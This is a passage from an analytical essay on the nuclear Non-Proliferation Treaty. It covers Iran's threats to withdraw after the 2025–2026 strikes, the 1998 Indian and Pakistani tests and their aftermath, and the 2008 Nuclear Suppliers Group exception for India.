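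Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave the treaty since Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025. Three days after the attacks began, Reuters' *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT* (2025) quoted Baghaei on a withdrawal bill. A parliamentary committee drafted one that September, when United Nations sanctions returned. Israel and the United States began a new round of strikes on 28 February 2026, and *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) describes another bill introduced a month later. The Guardian Council can veto any such bill. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in an interview that Iran could leave the treaty if it was attacked again, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

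Iran has stopped doing much of what membership requires. In mid-2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade, and inspectors cannot verify where much of it is.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects the Council to take no action, because Russia and China both voted against the report and can veto any resolution. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports Baghaei's reply that the American and Israeli attacks caused the supposed noncompliance.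 This may excuse the IAEA's loss of access since June 2025, but it does not answer the board's earlier finding of a breach, made the day before Israel attacked.

Analysts who spoke to DW doubted that Iran would gain by leaving. Shahin Modarres, a security researcher, said that staying in while limiting inspections kept other governments unsure of Iran's intentions, whereas withdrawing would amount to declaring them. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, thought withdrawal would complicate Russian help with nuclear power and raise the risk of another attack. The three-month notice period would add to that risk by giving Iran's enemies time to act. Melnikova (2026) reports in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that Russia and China do not support withdrawal.

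### Is a member near the bomb worse off than an outsider with one?

Many Iranians think membership has done them no good. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, links growing calls for withdrawal to the failure of international safeguards to protect the country's nuclear sites. According to Xinhua's *Iran says parliament considering withdrawal from non-proliferation treaty* (2026), the Tasnim news agency argued in March that the IAEA owed Iran support for peaceful nuclear technology but had instead encouraged Iran's enemies.

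Other countries' experience gives this complaint some force. Iraq and Syria were both members when Israel bombed reactors there, in 1981 and 2007 respectively. Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and no foreign power has bombed their nuclear plants to disarm them. North Korea broke its promises, left and built a bomb, and it has not been attacked either. A government could conclude that the worst position is to be a member with a program that frightens other states but no weapon to deter them.

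An Iranian member of parliament, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, drew nearly that conclusion in September. He said that Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, and that merely announcing an exit could bring extra costs, as the Egyptian news site Veto reported in *Iranian Parliamentary Proposal to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026). Following his advice would mean breaking Article II before withdrawing, the kind of conduct the drafters hoped to deter when they fixed the 1967 date.

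One reply is that the countries had made different promises. Du Preez and Potter point out that India and Pakistan were under no treaty constraint when they tested, whereas North Korea had pursued a bomb in violation of its obligations. On this view, Iran's troubles come from breaking its safeguards agreement, and other states would have less to hold against it had it complied. This distinction describes the law fairly but does not fully explain how governments behaved. Du Preez and Potter also observed that the NPT's parties were living with India's and Pakistan's weapons despite objecting on principle, and warned that a weak response to North Korea would send a conflicting message about the security benefits for members in good standing.

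A better reply is that the comparison does not isolate the effect of membership. Nearly every country had joined the treaty by the 1990s, so almost any state whose nuclear program alarmed its enemies after that was bound to be a member. States outside the treaty were also in danger while they were building their bombs, as India's 1979 threat to "smash" a Pakistani test suggests. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul long before it had a bomb, which helps explain why nobody attacked it. Japan, a member with enrichment and reprocessing plants and tonnes of separated plutonium, has been neither bombed nor sanctioned, because inspectors see all of it and few governments doubt Japan's intentions.

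There is little evidence that joining the NPT made Iran less safe, and more evidence that having a weapon deters attack better than membership does. The treaty offers no good substitute for that deterrence to a state with powerful enemies. The states that gave up weapons received very different things in return, and some of the benefits proved unreliable.

| State | Class entered | What it gave up | What it received |
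| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China and France | Nuclear-weapon states, 1992 | Freedom to transfer weapons or export without safeguards | Recognized status, with their arsenals intact |
| South Africa | Non-nuclear-weapon state, 1991 | Six bombs and an unfinished seventh | Nuclear trade and a place in the bodies that govern it |
| Belarus | Non-nuclear-weapon state, 1993 | 81 Soviet warheads | Security assurances and American aid |
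| Kazakhstan | Non-nuclear-weapon state, 1994 | About 1,400 Soviet warheads | Security assurances and American aid |
| Ukraine | Non-nuclear-weapon state, 1994 | About 1,900 Soviet warheads | Security assurances, which Russia broke; reactor fuel and American aid |
| North Korea | Non-nuclear-weapon state, 1985; announced its exit in 2003 | Plutonium production, from 1994 to 2002 | Fuel oil, but never the promised reactors; sanctions after its first test |

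## The 1998 tests and the refusal of nuclear-weapon status

In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and announced that they had them. Other governments could no longer ignore the weapons, as they had Israel's, or argue over whether a test was "peaceful", as they had after India's 1974 test. They refused to recognize either country as a nuclear-weapon state and imposed sanctions, most of which lasted only months. American officials then spent two years negotiating the terms on which they could tolerate the weapons.

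### A permanent treaty and a ban on tests

The NPT's parties had to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and on 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Until then, a government outside the treaty could hope that the parties would renegotiate the division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states as a condition of renewing it. The extension ended that hope for India, which had refused to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1968, and made the division permanent.

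The same conference adopted a set of principles known as Decision 2. Under paragraph 12, new nuclear supply to non-nuclear-weapon states should require full-scope safeguards and a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The main exporters had adopted the safeguards condition as their own policy in 1992, and now all the treaty's parties endorsed it. Decision 2 is a political commitment and did not amend the treaty, but any later exception for India would contradict a principle every party had accepted.

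Decision 2 also called for a treaty by 1996 that would ban all nuclear tests. India had campaigned for a test ban since 1954, and this one would apply the same rule to everyone, but Indian diplomats opposed the text. They objected that it set no timetable for disarmament and that the five recognized powers, having finished their tests, could keep improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. China had tested again four days after the NPT's extension, and France had resumed testing that September.

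India's other objection was to the treaty's rules for entry into force. Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states, including India, Pakistan and Israel, all of which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified could meet to decide how to speed things up. According to Outlook India's *Like Balm On Aching Joints*, India saw this as authorizing action against countries that had not signed. That reading stretches the text, which allows only measures consistent with international law, but the clause did put India under pressure with a deadline. Requiring all 44 states to ratify also gave each of them a veto over entry into force. India blocked the text in Geneva in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large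 majority. The treaty has still not entered into force.

### Why India tested

In a letter to President Clinton on 12 May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee blamed a deteriorating "nuclear environment" for India's tests and alluded to China and Pakistan. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and had supplied Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. But relations between India and China had been improving since 1993, so the Chinese threat does not explain the timing of the tests well.

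The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* sets out the domestic explanation that many observers preferred. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, had taken office in March at the head of a fragile coalition of 13 parties, and its previous government had lasted 13 days. The BJP had long wanted to test, and polls showed that most Indians agreed. Prestige was part of the appeal. In 1994, Muchkund Dubey, a former foreign secretary, had called the bomb option "a currency of power."

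The domestic explanation is also incomplete, because a Congress Party government had prepared a test in late 1995 and reportedly backed away after American diplomats intervened. India's scientists were therefore ready before the BJP came to power. The test-ban treaty gave them a reason to hurry, since testing would have worse consequences for India once most of the world had signed and the conference date of September 1999 had arrived. The most likely explanation is that the treaty and the rivalry with China made Indian officials want to test soon, and the BJP was willing to accept the consequences.

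### The tests of May 1998

India exploded three devices at Pokhran on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Indian scientists estimated the largest at 43 kilotons, nearly three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and described it as thermonuclear, meaning that a fission explosion sets off a fusion one. Some outside experts doubted that the fusion stage had worked properly. The tests surprised American intelligence. A month earlier, Indian leaders had reportedly assured visiting American officials that no change in nuclear policy was imminent.

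Clinton sent Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott to Islamabad to dissuade Pakistan from testing in response to India. One possible inducement was a settlement over the F-16s that Pakistan had paid for but never received. Pakistan nevertheless announced five tests on 28 May and one more on 30 May. "We have settled the account," Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said on television. Pakistan's leaders had been reluctant to test first because they expected the international response to hurt Pakistan more than India, but after India's tests, public pressure made it hard not to respond.

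Vajpayee told parliament on 27 May that India was now a nuclear weapon state and that this was not a status "for others to grant". He was right in the ordinary sense of the words, but the new tests did not change India's status under the NPT's definition.

### Resolution 1172

On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*. It condemned the tests and then asked for a great deal, in language of varying strength. The Council:

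- demanded that India and Pakistan carry out no more tests
- called on them to stop their weapons programs, deploy no weapons, and cease developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles and producing material for bombs
- urged them to join the NPT and the test-ban treaty "without delay and without conditions"
- encouraged other states to prevent exports that could help either program

Joining the NPT without conditions meant joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state and giving up the bomb. In paragraph 11, the Council recalled that under the treaty "India or Pakistan cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State". This added nothing legally to Article IX(3), but it put all five recognized powers on record against an exception. The Council used nearly the same words about North Korea eight years later.

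Unlike the North Korean resolution, this one imposed no sanctions, and the Council did not invoke the chapter of the United Nations Charter that lets it order them. It said only that it was ready "to consider further" how to ensure that the two countries complied. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, noted the absence of sanctions and said that the economic sanctions some governments had already imposed were unjustified. As a permanent member, Russia could have vetoed any sanctions proposed in the Council.

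The debate afterwards, summarized in the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), shows why governments cared about nuclear-weapon status as well as the weapons. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, said that officially granting that status would undermine the non-proliferation regime. Slovenia's delegate said that tests would not bring the "coveted status". Gambia voted for the resolution but called it untenable to have different rules for different states. Costa Rica's delegate conceded that, for reasons of "global balance", the Council had not protested earlier nuclear tests, but said this should not set a precedent. Pakistan's representative blamed the Council for emboldening India by neglecting its duties.

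### Sanctions that hurt the weaker country

In the United States, the tests triggered the Glenn amendment's sanctions for nuclear explosions. No president had used this provision before, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* points out that the provision had no procedure for ending sanctions. Officials took until 18 June to publish the details of the sanctions.

Fourteen countries suspended aid programs, according to Daniel Morrow and Michael Carriere's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1999). Only Japan's programs were large. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans to India and suspended its lending to Pakistan. The United States held less than 18 percent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank and could not block loans alone, so it mattered more that the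 other large industrial democracies and several smaller countries agreed to oppose all but humanitarian lending.

India lost $51 million in American aid, and about $500 million of pending American exports lost their government financing. The larger effect came through private investors. Net capital inflows from April to June 1998 were $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a drop equal to about 1 percent of India's annual output. Besides the sanctions, investors were worried about the Asian financial crisis and the government's June budget. Morrow and Carriere judge from stock-market movements that the sanctions were a significant cause of the drop but not the main one. India made up the loss by selling more than $4 billion in bonds to Indians living abroad.

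Pakistan had no such cushion. It was counting on another $1.2 billion from an IMF credit, which the coalition delayed. By early November its foreign currency reserves had fallen from $1.4 billion to $458 million, and the government had halved its growth forecast from 6 percent to 3.1 percent. The government made things worse by freezing foreign currency accounts, which stopped Pakistanis abroad from sending money home. Although Pakistan tested second, in response to India, it suffered far more economically because it was already closer to bankruptcy.

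The United States began lifting its sanctions almost at once, although neither India nor Pakistan had given up a weapon or joined the NPT. In July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt credits for farm exports, and Washington said it would not block IMF help for Pakistan. In October Congress gave Clinton authority to waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and he used it in early November to restore export credits and bank lending. The following year Congress let the president waive the rest. President George W. Bush did so on 22 September 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Taliban after the September 11 attacks.

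Morrow and Carriere argue that the sanctions ended too soon to show whether they could have changed India's or Pakistan's policy. They still think the economic harm was large enough to make some future government hesitate. But such a government might also notice how quickly the harm stopped.

### Talbott and Singh

The United States sought concessions in return for lifting sanctions. Talbott met fourteen times with Jaswant Singh, Vajpayee's envoy and later foreign minister, between June 1998 and the end of Clinton's term. Talbott held parallel talks with Pakistan.

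The five recognized powers and the Group of Eight had issued about a dozen demands. Talbott reduced them to four "benchmarks" for India, none of which required it to disarm. The declassified *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh* (28 December 1998) lists all four. Some accounts give five because they include better relations between India and Pakistan.

| Benchmark | What Washington wanted | What India had done by January 2001 |
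| --- | --- | --- |
| Test ban | Signature and ratification of the treaty | Declared a moratorium on tests and said it was prepared to sign, but did not |
| Bomb material | A halt to production, before any treaty required one | Agreed to negotiate a treaty and kept producing |
| Strategic restraint | Limits on types and numbers of missiles; warheads stored away from them | Accepted no limits; tested a longer-range missile in April 1999 |
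| Export controls | Rules that met the highest international standard | Agreed to tighten its rules |

In the letter, Talbott acknowledged that India would keep its weapons and would not join the NPT "in the near or even medium term". If it met the benchmarks, Washington would lift the sanctions and build up trade, scientific ties and some energy cooperation. Nuclear trade would remain restricted because the United States had obligations to the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Talbott was thus offering India normal relations for meeting the benchmarks, but its status under the treaty would have stayed the same however well it behaved.

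After the seventh round of talks, in Rome, Talbott wrote in a secret memorandum to General Joseph Ralston that the Indians wished to be accepted as "a de facto and even de jure nuclear weapons state". That is hard to reconcile with Vajpayee's claim that the status was not for others to grant. Talbott reported no movement on the benchmarks and complained that the French were courting India with talk of civil nuclear cooperation. He argued that even after a breakthrough, India "must pay an ongoing price" for staying outside the NPT, or the treaty would be in jeopardy. He said publicly that month that the United States would not concede "even by implication" that India or Pakistan had become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

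The test ban had looked like the easiest benchmark to reach. India already had its test data, so it had less to lose by signing, and Outlook India argued that the treaty no longer constrained the country's security. In September 1998 both prime ministers told the General Assembly that they were prepared to adhere to the treaty, though Sharif expected the sanctions to end first. But on 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, which left American diplomats asking India to ratify a treaty that their own country had refused to ratify.

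Judgments of the outcome differ slightly. A review of Talbott's memoir published by the Arms Control Association says that India and Pakistan met none of the benchmarks while he was in office. Washington Monthly counts one Indian concession, an agreement on export controls, and calls it arguably the least important for curbing India's own program. That is fair, though export controls also affect whether anyone else gets the bomb, as Khan's customers show. Talbott conceded in an interview with Rediff, *Jaswant achieved more of his objectives than I* (2004), that Singh had come out ahead. India had kept its options open while the sanctions weakened, and in March 2000 Clinton made the first visit to India by an American president in 22 years.

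### A protocol for three states

Because India, Pakistan and Israel would not give up their weapons to join the NPT and could not join with them, some analysts thought they should sign a different agreement. The best-known proposal came from Avner Cohen, the historian of Israel's program, and Thomas Graham, Clinton's special representative for arms control when the treaty was extended in 1995. In *WMD in the Middle East* (2004), they call an amendment to admit the three as nuclear-weapon states "a political impossibility". They suggest a kind of associate membership instead, through a separate agreement signed by the three and by the NPT's depositaries, the United States, Russia and Britain.

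The three would keep their nuclear programs, and other governments could acknowledge that they had them. In return they would have to:

- cooperate with the international system of nuclear export controls
- conduct no nuclear tests
- phase out the production of material for weapons
- neither use nuclear weapons first nor threaten to

The last three of these terms go beyond what the NPT requires of the five recognized powers, and the United States rejected a promise of no first use for itself. In the same month as the Rome talks, Talbott warned European allies against even speculating about one in public. India had already announced a policy of no first use, but Pakistan relied on the threat of first use to offset India's larger army and would have found that clause very hard to accept. *An NPT for Non-Members* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2004) notes that Israel would have had to admit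 that it had nuclear weapons.

The main objection is that the protocol would reward proliferation. Jenny Nielsen makes this argument in *Engaging India, Israel and Pakistan in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2007), which compares ten such proposals. Well over 180 countries had given up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspection. The protocol would give three holdouts legitimacy while they kept their arsenals, and any disarmament duty would probably be as hard to enforce as Article VI. Nielsen thought some members might start to consider withdrawing from the NPT. She worried most about Egypt and its neighbors, which had demanded for decades that Israel join the treaty and would now see other governments formally accept its nuclear weapons.

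Cohen and Graham answered part of this. The three countries had never joined the treaty and so had not broken it, and the protocol would be closed to countries that had, such as Iran and North Korea. That removes the incentive to leave the NPT and sign the protocol instead, provided that everyone believes the list will stay closed. But the protocol would have repeated the NPT's 1967 cutoff with a later date. It would have admitted three countries by name and offered no graduation path, since it set no criteria that a fourth could meet.

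By 2004 the objection had also lost some of its force in the cases of India and Pakistan, because the United States had lifted its sanctions without getting any of these commitments. The protocol would have added obligations for two countries whose nuclear weapons were already tolerated. The objection remained as strong as before in Israel's case.

Other proposals tried to avoid the problem by offering less. In 2005, five analysts at the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the Security Council replace Resolution 1172 with a new resolution covering Israel as well as India and Pakistan. It would welcome promises by the three on testing, exports and the security of nuclear material, but they would still be unable to buy reactors. This would have offended fewer NPT members, but it gave the three little reason to agree. Every version faces some form of this trade-off, because countries that kept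 their promise resent the same terms that attract a holdout.

In 1984 M.J. Wilmshurst proposed an amendment to the NPT that came closer to a real rule of admission. It would have added a class of "potential nuclear-weapon states" for countries that were able to make and test a bomb but had not done so. Any country that met this definition would have qualified. Nielsen writes that after the 1998 tests only Israel would still qualify. Since the class was for countries that had not built a bomb, other governments would also have had to treat Israel's silence about whether it had one as a denial.

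John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, revived the idea of a separate treaty in *Challenges and Opportunities for Extending NPT-Related Commitments to the Non-NPT States*, a policy brief of September 2014. He pointed out that nuclear-armed states outside the NPT could already accept much of what it requires of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states: not helping others acquire nuclear weapons, requiring safeguards on exports, and negotiating on disarmament. He doubted that India would sign anything labelled a protocol to the NPT, which it regards as discriminatory, and noted that nobody had formally proposed such a protocol.

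The reward India wanted most was civil nuclear trade, which these plans mostly withheld. Some supporters of India were already suggesting that suppliers sell it reactors in exchange for safeguards on part of its program. In December 2003, Marvin Miller and Lawrence Scheinman advised against such a bargain in *Israel, India, and Pakistan*. They favored bringing the three states into export controls and a treaty on bomb material, but warned that selling them nuclear technology would blur the distinction between countries that had joined the NPT and those that had not.

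## The exception for India, 2005 to 2008

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in Washington that the United States would try to reopen nuclear trade with India. Talbott had told India in 1998 that this trade would stay restricted even if India met every American benchmark. Bush offered it without asking India to stop making weapons material. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), by then 45 governments, agreed to the India exception, which let NSG members make nuclear sales to India even though much of the country's nuclear program would remain closed to inspectors.

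### The bargain of July 2005

Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with other governments to change the exporters' rules. Singh promised that India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civil ones to IAEA inspectors and accept an Additional Protocol for them. He also promised to continue India's moratorium on tests, tighten export controls and support a treaty banning the production of bomb material. The Indian embassy described these last three commitments as existing policy.

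Bush's officials wanted a partnership with India that went beyond nuclear trade. A January 2004 accord had already promised cooperation on space, high technology and missile defense. A US official quoted by the Arms Control Association said the accord was meant to help India become "a major world power in the 21st century". Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns told senators in November 2005 that India had made civil nuclear trade the central issue in the new partnership. James Leach, the congressman who had predicted the waiver for Pakistan in 1987, thought Washington should have offered to support a permanent Indian seat on the Security Council.

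India badly needed fuel. An Indian official told the BBC soon after the announcement that the country had only enough to last until the end of 2006 and that without the deal it would have had to start closing reactors.

### Which reactors went on which side

The two governments agreed on India's separation plan in March 2006, when Bush visited New Delhi. The plan covered 22 power reactors running or under construction. *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (Rajaraman, 2008) lists them with their electrical capacities.

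| Treatment | Reactors | Capacity (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under safeguards in any case, because imported | Tarapur 1 and 2, Rajasthan 1 and 2, Kudankulam 1 and 2 | 2,620 |
| Newly offered for safeguards, in stages up to 2014 | Rajasthan 3 to 6, Kakrapar 1 and 2, Narora 1 and 2 | 1,760 |
| Kept outside | Kaiga 1 to 4, Madras 1 and 2, Tarapur 3 and 4 | 2,350 |

The deal put 14 of India's 22 reactors under inspection, the figure its supporters usually cited, but six of those would have been inspected anyway. The other eight were among the 16 reactors India had built for itself, and they made up about 43 percent of that group's capacity.

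India also kept its enrichment plants and most of its reprocessing capacity outside safeguards. Dhruva, a research reactor that made plutonium for weapons, stayed outside too, as did CIRUS until India closed it in 2010. The most important exclusion was a large breeder reactor under construction at Kalpakkam, designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. More than 11 tonnes of plutonium in fuel already discharged from India's uninspected power reactors also remained available for any use.

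A plant could stay on the closed list without doing military work. The plan left out civil facilities inside a larger site of "strategic significance", and the eight closed power reactors kept supplying the public grid. According to a Harvard paper described by Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper, India told the IAEA in 2008 that it had three kinds of facility: safeguarded civilian, unsafeguarded civilian, and military. India alone would decide the category of any future reactor.

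### Congress and the question of another test

American law still barred nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards, and the 1967 definition classed India as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Congress made an exception for India alone in the Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006. The House had passed its version by 359 votes to 68, and the Senate had passed its own by 85 to 12.

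The act let the president exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope condition and from the export ban triggered by the 1998 tests, but another Indian test would still trigger a ban. The president first had to certify seven things, including a credible separation plan, IAEA approval of a safeguards agreement, and a consensus decision by the NSG. Any NSG member could therefore stop the deal. The act also barred American help with enrichment or reprocessing, except in a few multinational projects.

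American and Indian negotiators finished their bilateral agreement in July 2007. It was much vaguer than the Hyde Act about a future nuclear test, which, the Congressional Research Service explains, it never mentions explicitly. Either government may end the agreement for any reason on a year's notice, and may stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail. The two must first consider whether the problem arose from "a changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states. India could use that clause to argue that a test in response to a Chinese or Pakistani one should not end the trade, but the United States would not have to agree. It could also demand the return of what it had supplied.

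The harder dispute was over fuel. Washington promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover interruptions "over the lifetime of India's reactors", and to bring together friendly suppliers if deliveries stopped. A country with decades of fuel in storage could test a weapon and still keep its power stations running, and a spokesman for Singh's Congress Party said so publicly in September 2008. But the Hyde Act called for any reserve to match reasonable operating needs. Bush told Congress that the fuel promises were political and not legally binding, and the State Department added that they covered only interruptions that were not India's fault. The senior Indian diplomat Shyam Saran said India was entitled to the lifetime reserve.

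### Safeguards that India could extend plant by plant

Singh then needed an agreement with the IAEA, but his allies delayed it. His government depended on communist and other left-wing parties that thought the deal would draw India into a strategic alliance with Washington. In November 2007 they let him open talks on condition that he show them the result before going further. In July 2008 he had the draft sent to the IAEA's board without showing it to the left-wing parties. Four parties withdrew their support, and Singh narrowly survived a vote of confidence on 22 July. The BJP, whose own government had sought Talbott's acceptance of India as a nuclear power, also opposed the deal.

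The board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, called it an "umbrella" under which India lists the plants it wants covered and can add others later. The agency cannot inspect anything India leaves off the list, which is the main difference from an NPT member's full-scope agreement.

Critics worried about a sentence in the preamble that lets India take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops. Anil Kakodkar, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, described these as "unspecified sovereign actions". If they included removing a reactor from inspection, the safeguards would last only as long as the fuel supply. ElBaradei replied that the agreement's specific rules on termination override its general clauses, and the State Department reported India's view that safeguards should be regarded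 as permanent. ElBaradei's reading of the text is sound, but a definition of "corrective measures" from India would have been more reassuring.

India's Additional Protocol, which the board approved in March 2009, leaves out most of the usual provisions and requires India to provide information only about its nuclear exports.

### Two meetings in Vienna

The United States weakened its proposal to the NSG after first circulating a draft in March 2006. That draft allowed a government to sell to India only if it was satisfied that India was still keeping all its commitments. The August 2008 version, which Washington submitted after consulting New Delhi, asked suppliers only to stay in contact and consult.

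The group met on 21 and 22 August and reached no decision. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), almost half the members had proposed a total of about 50 changes. Objectors wanted the text to end nuclear trade if India tested a weapon and to forbid sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

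On 4 September, the day the second meeting began, the Congress Party's spokesman said India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its national interest required it. The next day, however, Pranab Mukherjee, the external affairs minister, reaffirmed the voluntary moratorium on tests and the policy of no first use. In his *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), he also rejected any arms race and said India would not be a source of enrichment or reprocessing technology. Dawn reported that diplomats in Vienna welcomed the pledge but that some thought it did not go far enough.

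The Congressional Research Service finds no new commitment in the statement, but several governments said it was decisive. It probably helped by giving reluctant governments a fresh public promise to cite at home. The final decision refers to the statement by date.

*NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008), written two days afterwards by a supporter of the deal, gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Seven governments were still holding out after the first day. When the second session ended at 2:30 a.m., only Austria and Ireland still held out, asking for trade to end automatically after a nuclear test. China had reportedly encouraged them and called for a third meeting. Bush then telephoned President Hu Jintao, the Chinese delegation stayed away from the last session, and after three more hours the German chairman announced a consensus. Other reports from that week differ about who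 was resisting. World Nuclear News' *India reaffirms intentions as NSG ponders* listed China among the supporters on 5 September and described New Zealand as the final barrier.

The chief American negotiator, John Rood, credited Mukherjee's statement with providing momentum. WILPF cites an account of threats and intimidation against the six governments. Both explanations could be true. Under the consensus rule, a small country that kept objecting would have had to block the deal alone, against the wishes of the United States, Russia, France, Britain and India.

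New Zealand and Ireland put their own interpretations of the exemption on record, but neither interpretation bound the other 44 members. New Zealand said that an Indian nuclear test would make the exemption "null and void". Ireland said it understood that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology.

### The text of 6 September

The official version is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), which is under two pages long. Its first paragraph expresses support for the NPT and notes "the energy needs of India". The second takes note of seven steps that India has "voluntarily taken":

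1. deciding to separate its civilian facilities in phases and declare them to the IAEA
2. negotiating the safeguards agreement and obtaining the board's approval
3. committing to an Additional Protocol for its civil facilities
4. refraining from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lack it, and supporting efforts to limit its spread
5. setting up effective national export controls
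6. matching its control lists to the NSG's and committing to follow the group's guidelines
7. continuing its moratorium on tests and its readiness to work toward a treaty on bomb material

The exception, in the third paragraph, is "based on" these steps, but the text has no provision for what happens if India abandons one. It sets aside three clauses of the group's guidelines: the full-scope safeguards condition of 1992 and the two narrow exceptions to it, for safety and for old contracts. A parallel clause makes the same exception for dual-use goods. Members may now sell India reactors, fuel and related technology for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, provided each sale meets all the other guidelines.

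Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology "remain subject to" paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines. Under those paragraphs, suppliers should exercise restraint and encourage multinational plants instead of national ones. A buyer must also get the supplier's consent before using a transferred enrichment plant to produce uranium enriched above 20 percent. The objectors had asked for a prohibition, but this wording only restated rules that already applied.

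They did no better on testing, which the decision mentions only in referring to India's moratorium. If any member thinks that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", all members will meet and act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines. That paragraph gives the explosion of a nuclear device as an example of a serious breach and lists possible responses, including ending supplies.

If India tested again, the group would need consensus to cut off sales jointly, so one determined supplier could block the cut-off, just as one determined objector could have blocked the exception in 2008. Each government could still stop its own sales, and American law required Washington to do so unless the president obtained a waiver. But losing one seller matters less to a buyer with several others. Hibbs (2010), in *Moving Forward on the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, concluded that India might no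 longer worry about international sanctions if it decided to test again.

Under the remaining provisions, members tell one another about the transfers they approve, and the group's chairman consults India about changes to the guidelines. India could not vote on the rules it had agreed to follow, because the decision did not make it a member of the NSG. The decision also left India's military plants closed to inspectors and did not require India to sign the test-ban treaty or stop producing plutonium for bombs.

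The exception could not change India's status under the NPT, and American officials denied trying to. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told Congress in 2006 that "we do not recognize India as a nuclear weapon state". Ashton Carter, then at Harvard, had told senators in November 2005 that the United States would in practice behave as if India were one, selling it reactors and inspecting only what it offered. Both descriptions were accurate. Singh made a similar distinction in India's parliament in August 2006. He said the joint statement avoided the term "nuclear weapon state" because of its particular meaning in the NPT, but that India would be "very much on par" with the five in important respects. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called the decision a recognition of India's status as "a state with advanced nuclear technology".

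Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month of the group's consent, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It entered into force on 6 December 2008.

### Did the exception break the treaty?

Opponents' first argument relied on Article I, under which nuclear-weapon states may not "in any way" assist or encourage a non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons. India was still making them, and it was a non-nuclear-weapon state under Article IX(3). If foreign uranium fueled its power stations, India could use more of its own uranium for bombs. WILPF concluded that the deal violated Article I.

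The Bush administration replied that inspectors would keep imported material out of the weapons program, and that it had no evidence that India planned to make weapons from the uranium it saved. The Congressional Research Service considers India's plans irrelevant to whether the United States was keeping its obligation, and points out that inspecting the imports does not prevent the substitution. Congress was concerned enough to make the president certify that the agreement was consistent with Article I. Bush did so on 20 October 2008 without giving reasons.

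The administration could have defended the deal better by citing past practice. The United States and later Russia sold India fuel for Tarapur while both were bound by Article I and India had uninspected plants. If relieving pressure on India's own nuclear resources were enough to breach the article, those sales would be suspect too. Article I also binds only the five nuclear-weapon states, so the argument does not apply to Canada and Kazakhstan, large uranium producers that are bound by other parts of the treaty.

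Article III(2), which binds every party, allows supply to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under "the safeguards required by this Article". Since Article III requires full-scope safeguards of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members, the phrase could mean that any buyer must accept them too. The more common reading is that safeguards need only cover the material supplied or produced with the equipment. Exporters had followed this reading from the start, and they would have had little need to adopt the full-scope condition in 1992 if the treaty had already imposed it. The exception for India kept safeguards on everything sold, so it probably complied with Article III(2).

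The exception conflicted most clearly with Decision 2 of 1995, which called for full-scope safeguards and a binding promise to forgo nuclear weapons, neither of which India offered. The NPT's parties supported the same principle again at their 2000 conference. The American ambassador there said some people had asked whether to relax it for India and Pakistan, and that "the answer from NPT parties is clearly no". In 2008 the United States persuaded 44 other governments, all of them NPT parties, to relax it for India.

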